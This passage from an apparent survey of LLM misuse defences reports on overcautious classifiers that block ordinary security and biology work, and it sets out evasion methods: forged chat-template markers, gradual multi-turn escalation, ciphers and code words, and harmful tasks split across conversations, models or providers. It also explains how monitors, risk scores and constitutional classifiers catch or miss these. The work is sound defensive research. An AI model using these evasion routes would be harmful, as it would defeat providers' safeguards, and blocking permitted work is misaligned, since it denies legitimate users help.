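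Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined the tokenizers of 256 popular open chat models and were able to forge markers in all of them. Many tokenizers have a setting that makes them treat typed markers as ordinary text, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens the developer has listed as special, and many developers had left out the markers for tool calls and the model's private reasoning. With the setting on, the tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI were safe, but 84.7% of those in Alibaba's Qwen family remained vulnerable.

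Yang and colleagues propose nameless tokenization, which removes the written form of every marker from the tokenizer that processes messages. The surrounding software inserts the markers directly as numbers, so nothing a user types can turn into one. They tested this with 16,415 altered markers, with changes such as different capitals, added spaces, invisible characters and wider versions of the letters. Without protection, 27.3% of these produced a real marker, compared with 5.1% under the usual setting and none under nameless tokenization.

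The defence did not change how the tokenizer split any of the attack-free test prompts. Average accuracy on the tasks was 88.9% with the defence and 89.1% without it. Four of the five models scored the same with and without it, and random variation in the fifth accounts for the difference.

Filters that delete or replace the markers also blocked all the altered versions, but they damage legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a log that contains markers. On a test with such text, models scored an average of 8.5% with no defence, 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers and 59.9% with nameless tokenization.

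### What a correct marker can guarantee

Preventing forgery did not stop most of the attacks. Yang and colleagues gave five open models a simple task and hid the same order in the user's text each time, changing only what came before it. The table shows how often the models obeyed the order. The figures for tool results come from the two models that have a marker for them.

| What came before the order | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
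|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| A misspelled imitation of the markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Markers for a new user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Markers for a system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Markers for a tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

A misspelled imitation of the marker for a new user message worked almost as well as the real marker. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that writing style can outweigh the markers. The nameless tokenization defence made an imitation system message more effective. It kept the imitation's text inside the user's message as ordinary writing, and the models obeyed that text more often than when the markers were real.

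Real markers mattered more when the system message included a sentence telling the model to treat the user's text as data. With that sentence, the order alone succeeded 4.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, but adding forged markers for a new user message raised the rate to 98.3%. Nameless tokenization lowered it to 50.0%, and lowered the rate on Ministral 3 8B from 99.0% to 23.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b obeyed nearly every order with or without the sentence, so protecting its markers made no useful difference.

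Yang and colleagues also tested a small model trained with ASIDE. Forged system messages succeeded 98.0% of the time against the version without ASIDE and never against the version with it, even with the standard tokenizer. But accuracy on ordinary tasks was lower with ASIDE, at 74.7% compared with 86.1% without it.

ASIDE's zero means that no attack worked in that test, but another attack might. The zero for nameless tokenization would also hold for untried messages, because its markers have no written form, so the tokenizer cannot produce them from any text. The method guarantees only where the text came from. The model must still be trained to act on that information, and training makes it more likely, but not certain, to obey the operator.

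In many direct injections, the attacker doesn't forge anything. When a customer writes in plain English that the manager has lifted the ban, the software correctly labels the message as coming from the customer. Whether the model acts on the claim still depends on its training.

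## Detecting intent across messages and conversations, 2025–2026

Ranking instructions does little to stop the customer who asks about tropical fruit, then spiky crowns, then desserts, because he never contradicts the grocer. A monitor has to infer his purpose from several messages together, so its ability to catch him depends on how many of them it can see.

In their survey, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three observation scopes. At the turn level, a monitor receives only the current message or reply. At the session level, it receives one whole conversation, and at the cross-session level it can compare several.

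The word "pineapple" spelled with full stops between its letters can be spotted in a single message. Gradual escalation, as in Crescendo, is visible only across a session, because the sign of an attack is the direction the questions take. Some attack programs try many versions of a conversation and abandon those that lead nowhere. Each abandoned version may look like a customer who lost interest, so a monitor has to compare the versions to detect the search. If an attacker splits a task between separate conversations and combines the answers, no single conversation contains the whole task.

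Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested only attacks within one conversation, so their account of the cross-session level is based on analysis. It describes what a monitor would need to detect a careful attacker, though a careless one may reveal their intent sooner.

### How evidence adds up

Misuse is rare, so it remains unlikely even after a few suspicious messages. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations with the shop assistant is an attempt to get a pineapple recipe, and each of the customer's messages is three times as likely in such a conversation as in an ordinary one. The odds of misuse start at 1 to 9,999, and each message triples them.

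| Messages seen | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.6% |
| 9 | 66.3% |

If the grocer ended every conversation in which the probability of misuse reached 0.8%, he would cut off about 123 innocent customers for each attacker. By the ninth message, misuse is more likely than not, but the customer may already have the recipe.

Stronger evidence reduces the number of messages needed. If each message were ten times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use, four messages would raise the probability of misuse to 50%. But the calculation assumes that each message adds independent evidence. A customer who has asked about a spiky fruit will naturally ask how to peel it, so the second question adds less evidence than the first.

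### A running risk score

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that keeps a risk score for each conversation. It needs no training, because it prompts a language model to make the judgments. The model rates the current message from 1 to 5 and decides whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent. In suspicious cases, it also decides whether the assistant's last reply could help someone do harm. The score is

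*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

where *R* is the rating of the current message, and *H* combines the judgments of the conversation and the reply from the previous turn. *H* is zero if neither judgment found a problem. The system replies normally to a score of up to 2.0, replies cautiously up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It also adds a fixed penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns.

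Suppose *H* is 2.4 because a conversation has been moving towards pineapples. A message rated 2 would get a normal reply at the start of a conversation, but here it scores 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8, and the assistant refuses.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD against X-Teaming on two small open models. They compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, which they applied separately at each turn. The last two columns show how often the models refused questions from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless.

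| Defence | X-Teaming success, Qwen2.5 7B | X-Teaming success, Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests refused, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless requests refused, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 47.4% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 17.5% | 61.2% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 18.8% |

THRD stopped only 18% of the attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama at the first message. It stopped most of the others at the second, so it usually needed no more than two messages to stop an attack.

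The results were different for Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. PROACT and SAGE reduced its success rate from over 84% to under 7% on the same requests, although they examined each message separately. Under the scheme of Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, detecting such an attack requires comparing branches, but in practice its individual messages were suspicious enough without that comparison.

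It is less clear whether THRD makes much use of message order. When the researchers shuffled the earlier messages, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. Such small differences on 100 requests are weak evidence that order matters, though the researchers took them as confirmation.

THRD is slow. On one consumer graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama. Analysing the conversation history took most of that time.

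Once THRD has refused a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. Without this rule, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. But XSTest consists of single requests, so it doesn't measure how often the rule would lock out innocent users. If the system wrongly refused 1% of messages at random, it would lock users out of 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations. An attacker who gets locked out can start a new conversation, which resets the score.

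Ma and colleagues acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too strict for general-purpose chatbots. They also warn that attacks designed against THRD's prompts, or spread over much longer conversations, might succeed more often.

### Gradients in long conversations

Detectors can also examine the model itself. GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers describing how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the likelihood of that reply. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its gradient matches the average for known unsafe requests.

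Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested whether this works when the attacker spreads a request over several messages. They scored each group of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. Their attacks included the 537 conversations by human attackers that the Scale AI team had published, and 149 successful Crescendo conversations conducted by a program.

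The table gives their results on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Attacks | Harmless conversations | Messages scored together | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Written by a model | 3 | 0.98 |
| Human | Real | 3 | 0.76 |
| Human | Real | 1 | 0.81 |
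| Human | Real | All | 0.74 |
| Crescendo | Real | 1 | 0.50 |
| Crescendo | Real | 3 | 0.31 |

The detector looked almost perfect until the researchers replaced the model-written conversations with real ones. At a threshold where it flagged 8.7% of the model-written conversations, it flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Length may explain part of the difference, because most of the model-written conversations had only two turns. The real ones also included some jailbreak attempts, which the researchers left in because a deployed detector would face them too.

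In the test on real conversations, scoring one message at a time worked best, but it caught only about half of the human attacks while flagging 10% of harmless conversations. Scoring more messages together made the results worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. This explanation does not fit the results for Qwen2.5 7B, where scoring the whole conversation worked best, though every setting was close to guessing.

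When the detector scored three messages together, it gave successful Crescendo attacks safer scores than ordinary conversations. The attackers' messages were formal and neutral, while real users often write about sensitive or emotional subjects. The harmful content was mainly in the model's replies, which the detector did not read.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to disrupt attacks without detecting them. Many attack programs, including the one that automates Crescendo, use a judge's score for each reply to revise their next message. D-Judge is a small language model that rewords every reply before the user sees it. The reworded reply is meant to keep the original meaning but appear more harmful to a judge.

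Suppose the shop assistant makes a harmless remark about fruit with leafy crowns. If the judge gives the reworded version the top score, the attack program stops and reports success even though it hasn't obtained a recipe. If the score is lower but still inflated, the program builds its next message on a reply that brought it no closer to getting one.

A separate check tests whether the original reply and the new version imply each other. If they don't, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

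Gong and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, using 159 HarmBench requests. They measured success on the original replies because the reworded ones were meant to mislead judges. D-Judge reduced the average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best guard model, which examined turns separately, reduced it only to 40.4%. Two detectors that tracked the whole conversation did worse, at 50.2% and 54.2%, so access to more of the conversation did not by itself make a detector better.

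The protection depends on how the attack program works. X-Teaming succeeded 17.0% of the time against D-Judge, but 30.8% when it continued after reaching the top score. Telling the judge that replies might have been reworded did not change the 17.0% rate. In a test with a different scoring scale, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

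Honest users also get reworded replies. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, though a language model graded the answers and D-Judge is designed to mislead such graders. Scores hardly changed on a test of following exact instructions, which does not use a model to grade answers. D-Judge takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs an average of 1.5 versions of each reply in ordinary conversations, so it would add about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply.

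Gong and colleagues say D-Judge is unlikely to stop attackers who prepare their prompts on another model. It probably does little against people who read the replies themselves, because the replies keep their meaning.

### Divided tasks within one conversation

In decomposition, the parts of a task may have no obvious connection. A customer could get a recipe for pineapple upside-down cake by asking for a sponge recipe, then how to caramelise rings of fruit, then how long to bake a cake with fruit at the bottom.

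Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) proposed a sequential monitor to detect harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests. After each new message, the monitor checks the whole conversation for requests that together serve a harmful purpose. The researchers tested it on DecomposedHarm, a collection of such tasks for AI agents, and found that placing unrelated harmless requests between the parts made the purpose harder to recognise.

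Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested the approach on 582 harmful tasks from this collection, each split into three to thirteen requests. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks, while a sequential monitor caught 95.6%. A prompt from Yueh-Han and colleagues' study did about as well, at 94.9%.

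The wider view clearly helped, but a false-positive rate of 10% is very high for rare misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the sequential monitor would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real case.

Pramod and colleagues also measured alarm timing, counting an alarm as useful if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the task. The sequential monitor's first alarm did so in only 16.6% of harmful conversations. It usually came too early, often while the agent was still taking preparatory steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions instead of the content of the requests did better, with useful alarms in up to 49.5%.

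Most versions of those monitors still wrongly flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm. A language model wrote the agents' messages and tool results in these tests, so the rates may differ in real use.

### Divided tasks across conversations and models

An attacker can also put each part in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues call the general method Mosaic Prompts. The attacker must know the structure of the forbidden result so that he can request permitted pieces and assemble them. A customer who knows how an upside-down cake fits together can ask about the sponge, the fruit rings and the baking time on different days. To prevent this with an output filter, the grocer would have to block replies about sponge cakes.

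This argument shows that permitted replies can add up to a forbidden result, but not that everyone can assemble one. Someone who doesn't know which pieces they need, or how to check them, gains much less from the method than an expert does.

An attacker can also split a harmful task across different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. They used the capable model for the difficult but harmless parts of a task and the weaker model for the easy but harmful parts. The combination produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The capable model had not malfunctioned, so better safety training would not necessarily have prevented this.

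Attackers have used decomposition in real operations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. According to the summary in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. A separate program divided the operation into small tasks and presented them as defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. The case shows that a provider can reconstruct a divided operation afterwards, but it gives little indication of how many others go unnoticed.

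Brown and colleagues built a monitor to find such operations while they are under way. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one operation. Most requests never reach this last step, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

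The researchers hid hacking exercises, split into parts, in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the operations and wrongly blocked something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55% when 1.5% of harmless conversations were wrongly blocked. Real misuse may be far rarer than that, and Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

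Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that changing vocabulary could split one operation across several groups, so the researchers changed the system to compare related groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks it was not designed for, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt under different accounts. Requests from one person, taken together, can therefore expose an attack even when each conversation is short.

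### What linking conversations requires

The simplest way for a provider to link conversations is by account name, but an attacker can open several accounts. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but everyone else would lose anonymity too. Grouping requests by meaning, as Brown and colleagues do, doesn't require a name but may put a security student's questions with an attacker's.

The provider also has to keep some record of earlier requests. If the grocer deletes conversations after a week, the customer can keep two requests from being linked by asking about sponge cake today and fruit rings two weeks later. Longer storage prevents this but exposes more of innocent customers' conversations to staff, automated review and anyone who steals the data. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and linking conversations extends this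 surveillance from one conversation to a person's history, or to many people's.

None of this helps if the parts go to different providers. In the earlier calculation, eight telling messages raised the probability of misuse to 39.6%. If the customer sends four of them to the grocer and four to a rival shop, each shop would estimate a probability of only 0.8%. The shops could pool their records, but they would have to share their customers' conversations. Even then, they would miss any part the customer gave to an open model on his own computer.

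## Classifiers that check inputs and outputs, 2025–2026

In January 2025, Anthropic described a safeguard that checks each conversation separately, so it needs no record of a customer's earlier ones. One guard model checks the user's messages, and another checks the reply while the main model is still writing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed the system to stop universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most forbidden requests in a domain. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

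### From a written policy to a guard model

The process starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the guard models should block and what they should allow. The example for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The grocer's list might forbid prices and recipes for pineapples but allow questions about pineapple allergies. Without the allowed items, the guard models would block far more harmless requests.

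A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software turns these into many more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often with several changes at once. Another model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones, including very long prompts and attacks spread over several messages. Outside contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples without first collecting real attacks.

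Anthropic therefore trains the guard models on kinds of disguise that ordinary safety training tends to leave out. It makes them by retraining versions of Claude, so they are much more capable than the small classifiers with vulnerable tokenizers. Sharma and colleagues found that guard models resisted attacks better when they were larger, and when they were trained on more examples and more kinds of disguise.

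The input classifier reads everything the main model receives. It learns to block forbidden requests, as well as attempts to agree on a code with the model or to get a reply that makes sense only to someone who has seen the request.

### Stopping a reply midway

After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply.

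The classifier is trained to treat every opening of a harmful reply as harmful, even if it looks innocent. Each token adds −log *p*ₜ to the training loss if the whole reply is harmful and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) if it is harmless, where *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate at that token of the probability that the reply is harmful. The classifier therefore learns to raise its estimate as soon as the text contains signs of harm. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far in the reply. This matches how the classifier is used, because a single high estimate ends the reply even if the rest would have been harmless.

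Suppose the shop assistant is explaining a dessert and the threshold is 0.6. The estimate might be 0.05 after "First, peel", 0.3 after "the spiky skin", and 0.8 after "and cut off the leafy crown". The reply breaks off there, but the customer has already read the beginning. The grocer could prevent this by holding back each reply until it was complete, but then every customer would have to wait.

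Classifiers also depend on the software that stops a reply once it is flagged. In one test, an error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and this at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

### What the attackers managed

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. The reward was up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though that figure could be off by a third or more.

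None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five questions. The best reports mostly relied on rewording the questions until they were nearly harmless, or on getting very long replies that happened to contain many of the points the automatic judge checked for.

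However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, with smaller guard models and a policy on chemical weapons, struck a more practical balance between blocking attacks and answering ordinary requests. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The attacks included disguises that the researchers had left out of the training examples.

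The improved version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The refusal rate depends on the policy, and a version covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The improved version needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone.

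From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a Claude model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic lists ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection among the most successful methods.

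The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic judge told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a criminal without expertise could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a provider can update them when it notices an attack.

Willison was disappointed that the original test counted only universal jailbreaks, since a technique that gets answers to some of the questions also reveals a weakness. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter standard because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But this assumes he can't find the missing answers elsewhere. Willison's objection is stronger for an attacker with some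 expertise, who may need help with only one step.

### Why a disguised question is no longer enough

An output check removes much of the advantage of token smuggling, because a plain answer to a disguised question still contains the word "pineapple". The customer therefore has to ask for a disguised answer and decode it, and disguises tend to make answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without either attack, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

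In an earlier comparison, Sharma and colleagues tested a random sample of the prompts people had used against the prototype. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The 14% figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question while trying to get it past the safeguards.

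An output check can still miss harmless words used as code, as Glukhov and colleagues had pointed out. If a customer arranges to call the fruit a "lamp", the assistant can tell him to peel the lamp and cut it into rings. An input classifier might catch the arrangement, but an attacker can break the request into pieces and scatter them through a long, ordinary text for the model to reassemble. Cunningham and colleagues found that both methods worked against the 2025 design.

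### Judging the reply together with the request

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then monitors the reply in the context of that request. This lets it connect the lamp with the fruit. It can also detect when the model starts reassembling a hidden question, which may be easier to recognise than the scattered pieces.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the two separate classifiers, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first stage does not refuse anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first is a fast model that only determines whether the content concerns biology.

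In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score *z* at each token from the internal activity that Claude already produces. It multiplies the numbers describing this activity by learned weights and adds the results. For one open model, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, so the harmless beginning of a harmful reply also counts as harmful. To keep the probe from learning to distrust such beginnings, the researchers average its score over 16 tokens and give each position *t* in the text the weight

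*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*)

where the sum covers all positions. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the probe already sees signs of harm. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the decision. The table compares the four designs. A serious flaw is a single attack that got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

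| Design | Computing cost compared with the first design | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

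Anthropic estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025. But the old design, with new training and thresholds, refused only 0.073% (first row of the table), so most of the drop did not come from judging requests and replies together.

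The evidence for better security is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the first design's rate of flaws, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is clearer evidence for the exchange classifier. Testers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

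Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours. Participants in the reward programme had found none for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier then blocks 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes.

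In general, if a share *r* of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *d* of these and blocks a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of blocks that are correct is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The next table changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 98.1% |
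| 0.05% | 5,000 | 84.0% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 34.5% |

Catching every harmful request instead of 95% would add only 50 correct blocks, so it would hardly change the last column.

A provider may still accept these numbers. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. That might be reasonable if the classifier guards information about weapons, but it would be absurd for trivial information. The provider should not suspend an account over a single block, however, because the user is almost certainly innocent.

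The average also understates how often some users are blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. A chemistry teacher may therefore run into the filter every week, even if most users never do.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless requests are especially hard to separate because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model for general use. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

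Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expects most jailbreaks to get only slightly past the classifiers, and so to get answers only to requests within the margin.

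Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. For now, they should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's system to test it. They should allow many low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but the margin covers much of this group. Debugging and fixing known flaws belong to the benign group, so blocking them is a mistake by Anthropic's own standard.

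After a brief suspension of the model, Anthropic added a stricter classifier and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Luta Security's founder, Katie Moussouris, replied in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such tasks are defenders' daily work. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can turn to open and foreign models.

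Others had complained before the stricter classifier arrived. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera of SECStrike.ai said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but his company's tests triggered the safeguards significantly more often. He said standard terms in defensive work, such as the catalogue numbers of known flaws, were often enough to trigger them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that customers pay twice the price of Opus and still get Opus's answers on security questions. Etay Maor of Cato Networks thought the protections would stop opportunists, but called them "speed bumps rather than barricades" for attackers with time and resources.

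Khera gave no figures for his own tests, and a security company's prompts will trigger such a filter more often than ordinary traffic does. But security work is where the blocks matter, so a low average block rate would not resolve his complaint. The stronger argument for the margin is that Fable 5 might find flaws no other available model can, in which case blocking it denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. For flaws that other models also find, Moussouris is right that the block mainly slows the defender.

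The margin was even wider in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost every request at launch. This lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions that counted refusals as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

Anthropic also had safeguards against some uses of Fable 5 in developing advanced language models, but at first users could not see when these took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised, made the safeguards visible, and warned that false positives might rise as it refined them. Users who can see a block at least know to try another tool or question the answer.

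A developer can reduce false positives by moving the threshold, but then the classifier misses more harmful requests. A better classifier can avoid this trade-off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company tried to build one for biology by rewriting the policy to set out harmless uses in detail, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, while professional work in virology and drug development still does not.

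Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, continued in this direction, blocking 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

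## Patches and what tests found after them, 2025–2026

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifiers because they blocked too many honest users. More often, developers change a safeguard because someone has got past it, and they call such a change a patch. In ordinary software, a patch replaces faulty lines of code, but a language model has no such lines to replace. Instead, the developer usually adds examples of the attack to the training data for the model or a classifier, hoping that it learns to recognize the method as well as the wording.

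### How a developer patches a jailbreak

Suppose a customer discovers that the shop assistant will discuss pineapples if he pretends to need help with a crossword. The grocer's engineers first reproduce the problem by sending his message in many new conversations, because replies vary and one success may have been luck. Next they write variants with other clues, puzzles and ways of asking. They retrain the guard model on these variants, mixed with ordinary messages that it should let through, and then test it on messages it has not seen.

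The final test needs both attacks and harmless messages. A guard trained only on attacks written as crosswords will miss one written as a riddle, and if its training included too few harmless puzzles, it may also block a customer who wants to order a puzzle book.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how widely such a fix works. They had seen others break one published defence after another within hours, so they proposed that developers watch for new attacks and block them quickly instead of relying on one defence to withstand every attack.

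The researchers chose six known attack methods, including Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking and ciphers. They gave each defence a few successful attacks of each kind, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions. For example, they gave a defence requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code, then tested it on requests in Morse code. In the altered version of Crescendo, the attacker's messages were in Base64 or had digits in place of letters.

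A language model summarised how one example attack worked and wrote similar attacks for other forbidden requests to build a training set. The researchers generated a thousand of these for each attack method and compared five ways of using them. One was to write search patterns that matched the attacks' text. Another was to retrain Llama Guard 2, the model that screened messages to GPT-4o and two smaller models.

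Retraining worked best. After seeing one example of each method, the guard reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and of the altered versions by 93.6%. The search patterns reduced the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions.

Without the generated variants, the retrained guard still let through an average of 12% of attacks, counting the familiar and altered kinds together. With a thousand variants per method, that fell to about 1.3%.

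Harmless users seemed largely unaffected. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it had been, and found that refusals rose only minimally on a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. However, the guard might make more mistakes on a provider's live traffic, because it had trained on conversations from the same collection, which leaves out those with inappropriate content, among the hardest to classify.

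Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep trying new ones in response to the patch. They acknowledged that people who knew how the patches worked might design attacks to evade them.

A patch also does not protect the first victims. The experiment assumed that a slower check could identify harmful replies after users had received them. Responding then may be enough if an attacker needs help over several weeks, but not if a single reply can cause serious harm.

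### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

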